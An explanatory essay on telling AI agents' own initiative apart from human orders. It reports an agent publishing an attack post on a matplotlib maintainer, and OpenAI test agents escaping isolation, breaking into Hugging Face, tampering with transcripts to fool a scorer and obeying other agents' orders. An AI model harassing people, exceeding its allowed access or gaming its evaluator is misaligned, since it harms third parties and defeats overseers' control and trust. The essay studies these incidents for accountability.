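Storage is an easier problem. An agent often sends the model the same long text at every step with a little added, so saving each input in full stores many copies of the same text. Logging software can instead save each document once and refer to it by its hash.

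A firm might compromise by keeping detailed records of actions that spend money or reach outsiders, and brief records of everything else. But an agent's initiative can start with an act that seems too minor to record in detail, as the complaint did when the packaging agent opened a spreadsheet. A brief record of the file's name, its hash and the time would be enough to show what the agent had read, if somebody had kept that version of the file.

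## How have investigators worked out whether an agent acted on its own?

People outside the firm that runs an AI agent usually can't read its log, and sometimes nobody knows who runs it. In February 2026 an AI agent publicly attacked a software developer, who had to rely mostly on public traces to work out what had happened. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that July, investigators could read the agents' instructions and much of what the agents had written while working.

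### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 he rejected a code change from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent then published a post of about 1,100 words on its own blog, attacking him. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on The Shamblog, Shambaugh describes the agent's post as an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code. The agent later posted an apology but left the attack online.

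MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, software that lets people run AI agents on their own machines. At first nobody came forward as its deployer, whom Shambaugh calls the operator. He later set out three explanations:

- **A human posed as an agent.** Somebody wrote the post, or had a chatbot write it, and published it under the agent's name.
- **A human gave the order.** The operator told a real agent to attack Shambaugh, or saw the attack coming and approved it.
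- **The agent chose the attack.** The operator did not order, review or approve the post.

A human originated the action under the first explanation, and also under the second if there was an order. The agent acted on its own initiative only under the third.

### What the public traces could show

GitHub, the site where programmers share and discuss code, records the time of each public action. A reader showed Shambaugh how to extract this data, and he found that MJ Rathbun had worked at regular intervals, day and night, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning. The attack came 8 hours into this 59-hour stretch. Shambaugh writes on The Shamblog that he considers the pattern good evidence that the agent was acting on its own.

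The pattern is strong evidence that software was doing the work, because a person would have had to sleep. It is much weaker evidence that nobody ordered the attack. GitHub's record would look the same if the operator had typed a one-sentence instruction in the eighth hour and then left the software to run.

Several other clues have the same weakness. The agent researched Shambaugh and produced posts of around 1,000 words faster than a person could have by hand. The posts contained made-up facts and had the headings, bold type and dashes typical of AI text. All of this would also be true if somebody had told the agent to write the posts.

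| Evidence | Against a human posing as an agent | Against a human order |
|---|---|---|
| 59 hours of activity, day and night | Strong | Weak |
| Research and long posts produced very quickly | Fairly strong | None |
| Typical AI writing style | Weak, since people can paste in chatbot text | None |
| An apology and no further attacks | Weak | Weak, though a troll might have carried on |

Some people pose as AI agents. Shambaugh cites an early study from Tsinghua University which estimated that 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network meant for AI agents, came from humans masquerading as bots. He notes that it is unclear whether these people wrote the posts themselves or told their agents what to post. In the second case, an agent did publish the post, but a reader would still be wrong to treat the idea as the agent's own.

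### The operator's statement and the "soul" file

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a social experiment. They said they had set the agent up to find and fix bugs in scientific software, and to blog about its work so they could follow it without getting messages. Their messages to the agent were mostly five to ten words long. When the agent reported that someone had commented on its code, they usually told it to respond without asking them.

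The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. The statement printed on The Shamblog includes the line "I did tell it what to say", but this is probably a slip for "did not", given the denials around it. The operator said that after the agent reported negative feedback, they told it only to act more professionally. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* points out that the operator never explained why they let it run for another six days.

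There are good reasons to doubt this account. The operator is anonymous, nobody can check the statement, and a person who had ordered the attack would want to deny it. The operator could also have sent the agent messages throughout the 59 hours. However, the operator admits telling the agent to answer people without asking first, a detail that somebody inventing a story to escape blame might have left out.

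The operator also published the agent's SOUL.md, a text file of behavioral instructions that an OpenClaw agent reads at the start of each session. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and contained instructions to have strong opinions, not to stand down when it was right, and to champion free speech. It also included instructions not to be an "asshole" or leak private information. It did not mention attacking people, and Shambaugh found none of the tricks people use to get around a model's safety training.

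The file makes the third explanation more plausible because it suggests how an agent might have responded aggressively to a rejection without being told to. MJ Rathbun also published a copy, which matched the operator's except for the missing last few lines. The match adds little evidence, since the operator controlled the agent and could have supplied both copies.

It is also unclear who wrote the file. OpenClaw's standard version includes an invitation for the agent to edit it. Some lines have human-looking mistakes, such as "Your a scientific programming God!", while others read like AI text. The operator said they did not know when the lines about standing down and free speech had appeared. If the operator wrote them, the attack was a fairly predictable result of a careless set-up. If the agent added them, it had also changed the instructions that shaped its later choices. A dated history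 of the file could show who added them, and Shambaugh had asked for one before the operator came forward.

The agent's comments were less useful. MJ Rathbun wrote that its operator's instruction not to waste time arguing with maintainers came only after the incident, which fits the operator's account. But it also claimed to have deployed itself and given itself this guidance. Shambaugh thought the comment was confused and advised against relying on it.

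### Shambaugh's odds

Shambaugh gives a 75% probability that the agent chose the attack, 20% that the operator directed it, and 5% that a human was posing as an agent. He thinks the operator probably wrote several lines of the file, the agent edited it, and the agent then researched, wrote and published the attack by itself. When the story spread, the operator was too interested in the experiment to stop it.

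One reader commented that the attack differed too much in tone from the agent's other posts, and suspected that somebody was using the agent to play a character. That person would have taken the rejection personally and could have had the agent retaliate with a single prompt. GitHub's record can't rule that out. Shambaugh's odds reflect his judgement of all the clues, and another careful person could reasonably think it more likely that someone ordered the attack.

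Whether an agent is more likely to have acted on an order or on its own depends on how often an agent set up this way would attack a maintainer without being told to, and how often operators order such attacks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 in 1,000 rejected agents would attack unprompted, and that 1 in 5,000 operators would order an attack that their agent then carried out. Unprompted attacks would then be about five times as common as ordered ones. If the rate for ordered attacks were also 1 in 1,000, the two explanations would be about equally likely. By Shambaugh's own figures, the agent was 3.75 times as likely to have acted on its own as on an order.

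He also thinks the answer matters less than many people assume, and finds neither possibility reassuring. Either somebody ordered the attack, and AI agents have made targeted harassment easy to carry out and hard to trace, or the software attacked a person who stood in its way without anyone ordering it. He says that if an agent can drift into such behaviour by editing its own goals, somebody could easily produce it on purpose.

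That is convincing about the danger to people in his position, who suffer the same damage either way. But whether the agent acted on its own matters for preventing the next attack. Warning operators not to order attacks would not have stopped an agent that attacked without orders, and a better SOUL.md would not have stopped an operator who wanted the attack. The answer can also affect who is legally responsible for the post.

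### Tracing the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an AI agent received a program with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to obtain a secret string called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, but it meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet. The agents got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models.

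| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet and set up a shared message board |
| 11–13 July | They broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed a security incident |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity in its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face incident |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly disclosed its involvement |
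| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators published their reports |

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in, and four from Hugging Face's disclosure, to work out that its own agents were involved. It told the public the next day in a notice that it updated as the investigation continued (OpenAI, 2026). The detailed reports came out 46 days after the break-in began.

OpenAI and Hugging Face connected the break-in to OpenAI's agents by comparing records. According to OpenAI's technical report, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials while dealing with the break-in. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail, because OpenAI learned it was responsible by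 trying to report a problem. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account.

These matches are strong evidence that OpenAI's agents carried out the attack, but they don't show whether anybody at OpenAI had told the agents to do it. Shambaugh had no comparable evidence; he knew which account had published the post but not who was behind it.

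Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several early signs of the problem or failed to act on them. One internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board in late May. On 27 June staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym test, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. The leaders who handled an outage in early July did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered. OpenAI had many of the relevant records at the time, but nobody had put them together.

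### Did anybody tell the agents to do it?

Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. They describe the results in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and the reasoning it wrote as it worked.

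Each agent had instructions to use only the specified flaw in its own target program, with a warning that any other approach would fail. Breaking into Hugging Face clearly fell outside these instructions, and many agents wrote this in their reasoning. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server. METR found no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) likewise describes what the agents did as "dangerous actions that no human directed".

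Earlier research found that an agent's written reasoning may not show what drove it. That problem matters less in this case because the instructions alone show that no one requested the break-in. The reasoning also shows that many agents had noticed the limit and carried on anyway.

The transcripts showed that many agents recognised that the activity was out of bounds, which corrected an early impression. Fortune (2026) had reported on 29 July that the models were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets and may not have considered what they did cheating. A Hugging Face employee who helped write its technical account said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He may well have been right that the agents meant no damage, but he was reconstructing events from the victim's side.

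### Why did the agents do it?

OpenAI and METR both reported that the agents were trying to cheat on the test, but they emphasise different reasons. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. METR found that they were mainly looking for information about the scorer, the program that would mark their answers.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) says that within four hours the agents had found a universal way to cheat, which let them work out the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got each flag, so they spent days trying to fool that check. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags at once.

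METR had AI software label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour for new participants. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason found in the agent's transcript | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
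| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When limited to one main reason per agent, the software listed the scorer for around 60 agents and solutions or other agents' records for roughly 30. METR warns that these two reasons were often hard to tell apart and that it didn't have time to check the labels carefully. OpenAI's explanation is therefore incomplete rather than wrong, though OpenAI also describes the agents' efforts to satisfy the scorer.

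Shambaugh's third explanation needs refining for a case like this. No human told the agents to attack Hugging Face, but a quarter of these 100 agents had an assignment from another agent or were following a division of labour. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent paused after writing that it should not harm real systems. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. The paused agent was not following a human order, but it wasn't acting entirely on its own. OpenAI had trained the main model to collaborate with other agents in some settings, which may explain why agents treated such messages as instructions.

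METR traced messages to the agents that wrote them to find out where an idea started. The search for Hugging Face credentials, for example, seems to have begun with a message on 9 July from an agent seeking access to a restricted dataset. Another agent found working credentials the next day, probably after a third had assigned it the job. Investigators would miss these steps if they asked only whether "the AI" attacked on its own.

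The agents themselves sometimes had trouble telling who had written what. On 13 July one of them reported that it had accidentally impersonated another. Some then began signing important messages with cryptographic keys, and METR counted 429 signed messages by the end of that day. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

### How good was this evidence?

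METR tested how complete its records were by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agent action that produced each one. It estimated that the records covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the main board, far more than Shambaugh had.

The agents had tried to deceive the scorer by tampering with their own transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts contained at least one action disguised as another. METR found only small, obvious tests of this method but could not rule out subtler tampering. It saw no sign that agents were trying to deceive human readers, which makes the reasoning in the transcripts somewhat more believable.

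The transcripts were also too long for people to read in full, so METR relied heavily on AI agents to read them. The agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. METR worries that its account may therefore be too charitable to the attackers.

OpenAI supplied the evidence, defined the period under investigation and could remove non-public information from the report. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. It says that the report notes any removal that mattered to its conclusions. It also admits that it considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future. Outsiders therefore depend on OpenAI for the records that would show a hidden human order, although these arrangements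 give little reason to suspect one.

OpenAI's staff also shaped the conditions for the attack on Hugging Face by choosing the tasks, time limits and training, though nobody chose the attack itself. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Some agents could keep working for days. OpenAI found that during training its models had sometimes received rewards after exploiting weaknesses in their environments, which made such behaviour more likely later.

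After the first disclosures, METR called for companies to study how such behaviour arises. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to conduct or review investigations into the "motives" behind serious incidents and how training and deployment produced them. METR's own investigation did not cover training, so the public has mainly OpenAI's account on that question.

### Why controlled tests are easier to read

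Outsiders can't be sure what instructions MJ Rathbun's operator gave it. But in a controlled test, researchers write the instructions themselves, so they can tell when an agent does something they didn't ask for. They can also repeat the test to measure how often this happens. If the packaging firm gave 1,000 fresh copies of its agent the same instruction to cut costs by 10%, and 30 of them complained to a regulator, the rate of unrequested complaints would be 3%.

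The July incident happened during a test in which OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the main message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack. That is at most 3.5% of all the agents, taking "tens of thousands" to mean at least 20,000. Among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined, but that rate leaves out the great majority of agents, which never used the board.

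The 700 agents also did not decide independently. They read one another's discoveries and gave one another jobs, so one agent's success could draw in hundreds more. At least one agent called the activity malicious and stayed out. A clearer test would run each agent alone and count how often it left its task.

After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model compromises systems outside its ExploitGym task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall to less than 1% of its original level when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in Codex, its coding product. OpenAI also found that a second model, which Codex can use to review risky actions, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the July runs it checked.

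These results suggest that the July rates are weak evidence of what happens in ordinary use of OpenAI's products. Most customers don't set an agent impossible hacking tasks with the safeguards off and let it work for days. But the results come from the company that sells the product, and a hundredfold reduction may still leave many incidents if millions of people use it. The results also apply only to agents that run with those protections. MJ Rathbun's operator wrote or accepted a different set of instructions, switched between models from several companies and told the agent not to ask before replying. Shambaugh could learn little about that set-up from a low rate in Codex.

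A more direct test would be to give the published SOUL.md to the same models, reject their code and count how often they attack. This would estimate how often agents attack without being told to, but not how often operators order such attacks, and judging his case requires both rates. If agents never attacked in thousands of runs, it would look much more likely that the operator had ordered this attack. The test would be imperfect because the file may have changed since the incident and the operator's mixture of models would be hard to reproduce.

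### Which evidence counted most?

These cases suggest a rough order for the evidence, from the best at separating initiative from instruction to the worst:

1. **A full record of the instructions.** The ExploitGym instructions showed that the attack on Hugging Face was unrequested. For MJ Rathbun, only the operator's description of their messages is public.
2. **A transcript made while the agent worked.** It can show when an idea first appeared and whether it came from a person, another agent or the agent itself.
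3. **Repeated runs under known instructions.** These show how likely an agent is to do something unprompted, but not whether somebody prompted it on a particular day.
4. **Standing instructions and permissions.** SOUL.md made an unordered attack believable. It would be stronger evidence with a dated history of who changed what.
5. **Timing and speed.** The 59 hours of activity made it unlikely that a human was doing the agent's work by hand, but left room for a one-line order.
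6. **Statements made afterwards.** The operator had reasons to deny giving an order, and the agent contradicted itself. Such statements are most useful when they reveal records that others can check.
7. **Writing style.** It may show that software wrote a text, but people can tell software what to write.

Matching credentials and accounts identify whose agent acted, not whether it acted on its own, so they are not on the list. In the Hugging Face case, they settled whose agent it was, and investigators may need them before they can find anyone's instructions.

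The amount of missing evidence in Shambaugh's case is probably small, since the operator says their messages were only a few words each. The dated originals would show whether the operator ordered the attack, provided that somebody could confirm none were missing. The companies whose models the operator used might be able to help if they kept the text sent to them, but the operator had switched between companies so that none of them could see everything the agent was doing.

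## When does naming the deploying human hide the agent's own initiative?

MJ Rathbun presented itself as an AI agent, so Scott Shambaugh knew from the start to ask whether it had acted alone. The regulator who opens the complaint about the old packaging supplier has no reason to ask, because the complaint comes from the firm's email account, carries the firm's name and looks like any other business complaint.

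This is masking: people attribute an act to a human, and nothing they can see suggests that an AI agent chose it. It happens when three conditions hold together:

- The act lies within the agent's permissions, so no system blocks it or raises an alarm.
- No principal specified the act or knowingly approved it.
- The record names only a person or a firm.

The complaint meets all three conditions. The manager had clicked "always allow" for email, nobody asked for the letter or saw it before it went out, and the regulator received only the firm's name. If the firm had blocked email to regulators, its staff might have noticed a refused request. If the manager had dictated the letter, the firm's name on it would have been accurate. If the letter had included a note that software sent it without human review, the regulator would have known what to ask.

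Whether naming the deploying human hides the agent's initiative also depends on who is looking. The firm's staff may be able to follow every step the agent took in their own log, while the regulator sees only the human's name.

Read strictly, the conditions also cover the contract with the new supplier, because the manager never specified a supplier. But she knew the agent would have to pick one, and any good offer would have served her purpose. One such hidden choice does little harm, though thousands biased in the same direction might do a lot.

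### Four tests

Someone who suspects masking can ask:

1. Did the instructions cover the act?
2. Would the principal have chosen it?
3. Would another model, given the same instructions, have done it?
4. Does it recur across unrelated principals?

The instructions did not cover the complaint, which did not contribute to the 10% saving. This is easy to establish if the firm kept her exact words, but it gets harder as instructions get broader. If she had written "deal with any problems you find in the supplier files", that would arguably have covered the complaint, even though she had never thought of it.

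She probably wouldn't have chosen to write to the regulator either, since the mismatch had an innocent explanation and a purchasing manager would normally ask the supplier about it first. Her own answer isn't reliable evidence, because she has every reason to disown a letter that lost an innocent supplier its largest customer, and she might have been happy to claim one that exposed a fraud. Better evidence would come from before the letter went out, such as whether she had ever reported a supplier or whether company policy required a lawyer to check such letters. Even if she would have chosen to complain, the agent still originated this complaint, but naming the firm would at least give a fair picture of what the firm wanted, and hiding the agent's initiative would matter less.

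To find out whether another model would have done the same, the firm can rerun the job, changing only the model. Suppose the agent's own model complains in 30 of 1,000 runs and another company's model complains in two. Since the instructions and files were identical, the difference must come from the models. If the second model complained 28 times, the cause would more likely be in the set-up, such as a file that makes the supplier look dishonest. But both models could also have learned the same habit from similar training, so agreement between them doesn't fully rule out either model as the cause. A single rerun would be almost useless, because even the agent's own model complains in only 3% of runs.

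Comparing unrelated principals whose agents run on the same model can help show whether the agents acted on their own initiative. Suppose the regulator finds 60 letters about suppliers' recycling figures, all sent within six months by firms in different industries. When asked, most of the firms reply that nobody requested the letter and that their agents run on the same model. Dozens of managers are very unlikely to have each wanted such a letter and then denied it. But finding no other letters would be little evidence that a person requested a letter, since an agent may do something on its own only once in 100,000 jobs.

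These comparisons also help show whether the firm's conduct or the model developer's needs attention. If every model complains when given this firm's files and permissions, the firm should change its set-up, but if one model complains at many firms, its developer should explain why.

### A lean too small for any one firm to see

Sixty odd letters would stand out in a regulator's files. A slight preference between two ordinary suppliers would not.

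Suppose 10,000 firms use purchasing agents built on the same model. In a year each agent makes 200 choices between supplier A and supplier B, whose offers are equally good, so an agent with no preference would choose A half the time. These agents choose A 52% of the time.

| | One firm | All 10,000 firms |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | 200 | 2,000,000 |
| Expected orders for A with no lean | 100 | 1,000,000 |
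| Expected orders for A at 52% | 104 | 1,040,000 |
| Standard error | 7.1 | 707 |
| Shift in standard errors | 0.6 | 57 |

The standard error is how much the number of orders typically varies by chance. For *n* choices between two equally likely options it is √(*n* × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7.1 for one firm's 200 orders, so four extra orders are well within it. Even with no lean, a firm would place 104 or more of its 200 orders with A nearly a third of the time, so someone checking one firm's records would see nothing unusual.

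In the pooled data, the extra orders grow 10,000-fold while the standard error grows only 100-fold, so the shift is 57 standard errors, far too large to be chance. An investigator would need data from only 79 of the firms to find a shift of five standard errors. If an average order were worth $10,000, the lean would move $400 million a year from B to A. The records would still attribute every order to the firm that placed it.

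The calculation assumes that the choices are independent, which is doubtful for copies of one model reading the same news. A rumour about B might make thousands of agents switch in the same week, and the 10,000 firms would then provide much less evidence than they seem to. If the correlation between any two choices were only 0.001, the standard error would be about 45 times larger and the 57 would fall to about 1.3.

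It also assumes that 50% is the right baseline. If A had improved its delivery times, it might deserve its 52%. The pooled data can show that A's share is not 50%, but not why. The cause might be the model's training data, a deal between A and the developer, or an unmeasured difference between the suppliers.

A developer or an outside researcher could avoid the baseline problem by showing the model pairs of identical offers and assigning the names A and B at random, so that anything other than an even split must come from the names. About 15,600 choices would reveal a two-percentage-point lean at five standard errors, without any customer's data. However, they would have to suspect a preference between these two suppliers before testing for it.

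Without such a suspicion, somebody has to search the real orders, and few parties could:

- The developer may handle requests from all 10,000 firms, but its contracts may stop it from keeping or analysing them. It would also be investigating itself.
- Supplier B can see its own sales fall, but not which model its customers use.
- A payment network can see who was paid, but usually not which offers the agent rejected.
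- A competition authority may be able to demand records from everyone. It would need a reason to start, and no customer has complained.

All of them would need to know which choices software made and which model it used, but a record that names only the purchasing manager omits this.

### Influence under human names

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger loss of human influence than a two-point lean towards one packaging supplier, and argues that this loss could happen without any AI system trying to seize power.

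The paper argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because both depend on people to do the work, pay taxes and staff offices. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and pay for labour about 60%. If AI does most of the work, that dependence weakens. The paper lists choosing suppliers among the business decisions that may pass to AI. It also describes a scenario in which politicians ostensibly make the decisions but ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them.

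Kulveit and colleagues don't focus on attribution. Combined with masking, though, their account suggests an argument that AI systems could gain economic or political influence while every trace reads as human or corporate action:

1. AI agents will make a growing share of the decisions that direct money and policy.
2. The records of these decisions will name only people and firms, so nobody will notice who chose.
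3. The agents' choices will lean in common directions.
4. Nobody will be able to reverse the result.

### Will people keep handing over decisions?

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to speed up the shift of control from humans to AI systems. A firm that keeps close human control over its AI systems will be slower and more expensive than rivals that don't, and may eventually go out of business. States face similar pressure from other states.

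Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of this kind include only feedback that makes the problem worse and leave out most of what societies do when a technology threatens them. He argues that people also organise, protest and legislate, so the future is likely to branch or reverse instead of moving in one direction. He borrows an image from a history of military technology, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

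Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but argue that pressure in one area spreads to others because companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to influence politicians and public opinion. This makes resistance harder but doesn't show that it will fail, though Jedlička doesn't claim that it will succeed either. The argument requires only a growing share of decisions, so its premise could be true even if a society resisted quite a lot.

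Jedlička's objection also depends on people seeing something to resist. He stresses that people respond to a situation as they interpret it. If every order and letter appears to come from a firm or a citizen, people may interpret a change caused by software as a change in what others want.

### Do people notice what others do in their names?

One could reply that people will notice what is done in their names. Public comments to government agencies are a good test of this, because campaigners have submitted many under the names of people who later disowned the comments.

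In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District voted 7–5 against rules that would have phased down gas heaters in much of Southern California. The board usually receives only a handful of emails about an agenda item, but it had received more than 20,000 opposing these rules. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026), the emails came through CiviClick, which advertises an AI-powered platform for advocacy campaigns.

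Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that the agency contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Of the five who replied, two confirmed that they had sent a message and three knew nothing about it. Staff also found an email thanking the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that the agency had drafted. In North Carolina, two county commissioners answered emails supporting a gas pipeline, then learned that the constituents named on them had not sent them.

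AI may not have written any of this. CiviClick's chief executive denies that it wrote the California emails and suggests that the three people may have forgotten sending theirs. The emails may not have decided the vote either. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* mentions, among other possible influences, a federal prosecutor's warning that he would challenge in court any ban or penalty on gas appliances.

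These are not examples of an AI agent's initiative. A public affairs consultant took credit for the California campaign, so a person chose the goal and, if the three were right, other people's names hid his part. The practice also doesn't require advanced software. Schneier on Security's *AIs and Fake Comments* (2021) describes how telecommunications companies paid millions of dollars for public comments, which contractors sent under names stolen from old files and hacked data.

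A British service comes closer to masking the agent's initiative. As Planning Magazine describes it, a citizen registers an objection to housing projects, and the system automatically files it against every project under review. The citizen has agreed to this and presumably wants it, much as the packaging manager wants boxes reordered when stock runs low. But a planning officer might reasonably assume that the citizen had looked at that project. If the service also wrote new arguments for each project, it would put the citizen's name on reasons that no citizen had considered.

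The American cases partly support the idea that people notice messages sent in their names. Three residents denied sending the emails, but only after the agency asked them, and 167 of the 172 people it contacted never replied. In North Carolina, people found out after commissioners happened to write back. People seem to discover such messages when someone contacts them about one, which most agencies have little time to do.

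Six months after the story came out, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1159 (Los Angeles Times, *California lawmakers crack down on AI used in public comment*, 2026). The bill prohibits knowingly using AI to falsely represent that a real person engaged with a government agency, and agencies would not have to treat messages from AI as if people had sent them. This is the kind of reaction that Jedlička says the gradual scenarios omit. But the word "knowingly" leaves a gap. If an agent wrote to an air board in a resident's name without anybody asking it to, its deployer could argue that they hadn't knowingly used AI for that.

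A forged letter is also relatively easy to recognise, because the person named on it can say they never sent it. A manager whose agent chose supplier A can't disown the purchase in this way, because she did authorise it and A's offer was as good as B's.

### Do agents have goals that last?

To gain influence for itself, an AI system would seem to need a goal that persists across tasks, which current agents may not have. Shkolnikov points out that the software around today's models usually supplies the objective, the schedule and the stopping rule. Some systems can rewrite their own prompts or code, but they keep the changes that improve an externally set score. So far, he has only proposed a drive that persists across tasks.

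Arbel and colleagues argue instead that AI agents already pursue goals of their own, because an agent acts on its own understanding of a task and develops subgoals along the way. Its final objective comes from its training, instructions and accumulated memories, a mixture that no human fully controls or observes. But a subgoal that ends with the task is rather different from a lasting plan.

A better reply is that the supplier example doesn't require memory or a plan. Every copy of the model has the same training, so each can lean towards A without knowing that the others do. Kulveit and colleagues likewise think society could drift away from human interests even if each AI system successfully follows its local instructions.

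This reply saves the premise but weakens the conclusion. If a model leans towards supplier A for no particular reason, A gains business and B loses it. People lose a little control over where the money goes, but no AI system gains any. To show that AI systems were gaining influence, researchers would have to find leanings that favoured AI systems, such as purchasing agents preferring suppliers that ran the same model, or AI advisers consistently recommending laws that gave AI more authority. They could test for both by randomly swapping names or options. A positive result still wouldn't prove that the model had a lasting goal, but it would matter much more than an arbitrary preference for one supplier.

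### Can somebody always stop it?

Every purchase in the example can be traced to a firm that paid for it. The firm can cancel the contract, revoke the agent's credentials or switch the agent off. As long as thin identity holds and each account has a human principal, AI systems don't have final control of the money.

This objection is strong when one agent does something its principal dislikes. It is weaker against the lean towards supplier A, because a manager who could stop her agent sees no reason to. If she did switch it off, 9,999 others would carry on. Her firm might also fall behind without it, if Kulveit and colleagues are right about competition.

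The developer, however, could correct all 10,000 agents by changing one model. A shared bias is powerful because it is concentrated in that model, but this also makes it easier to remove than the separate prejudices of 10,000 buyers, provided that somebody finds it and the developer is willing to act. Kulveit and colleagues think intervention is still possible, but they expect legal limits on AI's influence to work mostly as stopgaps, because complying with them means giving up something valuable, which creates reasons to get around them.

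So the argument supports the claim that people could lose track of who is deciding better than the claim that AI systems will take power unseen. Losing track is a problem in itself. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human disempowerment partly by the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and the scale of unsupervised AI spending. Nobody can calculate either from records that name only people and firms, so masking could hide the trend as well as the individual acts, whether or not the worst predictions are right.

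### When blaming the software lets people off

Recording the agent's part creates the opposite danger, because a deployer can then blame the agent. Air Canada tried something like this when it suggested that its chatbot was responsible for its own mistake. A better-prepared defendant might use the argument more effectively. Suppose a lobbying firm sends 20,000 forged letters and, when residents complain, replies that its agent chose the names without being asked. If the firm kept no log of its instructions, the claim would be hard to disprove.

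The excuse that "the agent chose it" would probably persuade some people. Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed a user less for a vague request than for a direct order, and Köbis and colleagues found that vague instructions also make people more willing to cheat. A firm that gives an AI agent a vague goal might therefore get the conduct it wants with much less of the blame. If courts and regulators also accepted this excuse as a defence, firms would have a reason to keep their instructions vague and their logs sparse.

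The tests for masking can also expose a false excuse. A lobbying firm that says its agent forged letters on its own should be able to produce the instructions it gave the agent. If other models also forge letters when given those instructions, the instructions should be examined closely. If the same model has never forged letters for any other client, the firm's story is less believable, though still possible. A principal who hoped for the forgeries also fails the test of what the principal would have chosen, even if they carefully avoided asking for them.

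People can also blame the wrong human. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this the "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human with limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the company behind it. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. A light in the control room led operators to believe a valve had closed, when it showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Many accounts nonetheless attribute the accident to operator error.

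The purchasing manager is in a similar position if she clicked "Allow" on 80 requests in a day. Her name is in the log beside the complaint, so the firm can point to her approval instead of its own choices about access and oversight. The firm might even make both mistakes at once, telling the regulator that the software did it and the manager that she approved it.

"The deploying human" can therefore mean either the firm or the manager. It is usually fair to hold the firm answerable to the old supplier, but whether it is fair to blame the manager personally depends on what she saw when she clicked.

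### Keeping liability and origin apart

One way to avoid both dangers is to keep liability with the human side and record the origin of the act separately. The old supplier could then recover its losses from the firm on the same terms whether the manager or the agent thought of the complaint. The log would still preserve evidence of which one chose to complain, for anyone who needs to understand why it happened or prevent it from happening again.

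Parts of this already exist. California bars defendants from arguing that the AI acted autonomously, but its rule doesn't require anyone to record what the AI chose. Besanson designed a log partly to prevent "attribution dilution" as work passes from one agent to another, which helps fill that gap. American aviation law also separates cause from liability to some extent, by keeping the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about a crash out of lawsuits for damages. But the Board is independent, whereas the packaging firm would be writing its own record.

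The main attraction of the proposal is that it encourages honesty. If the firm pays the same amount whether or not the agent acted alone, it gains nothing in a claim for damages by lying about this. Its records should then be more reliable, and others could use them to look for the same behaviour elsewhere.

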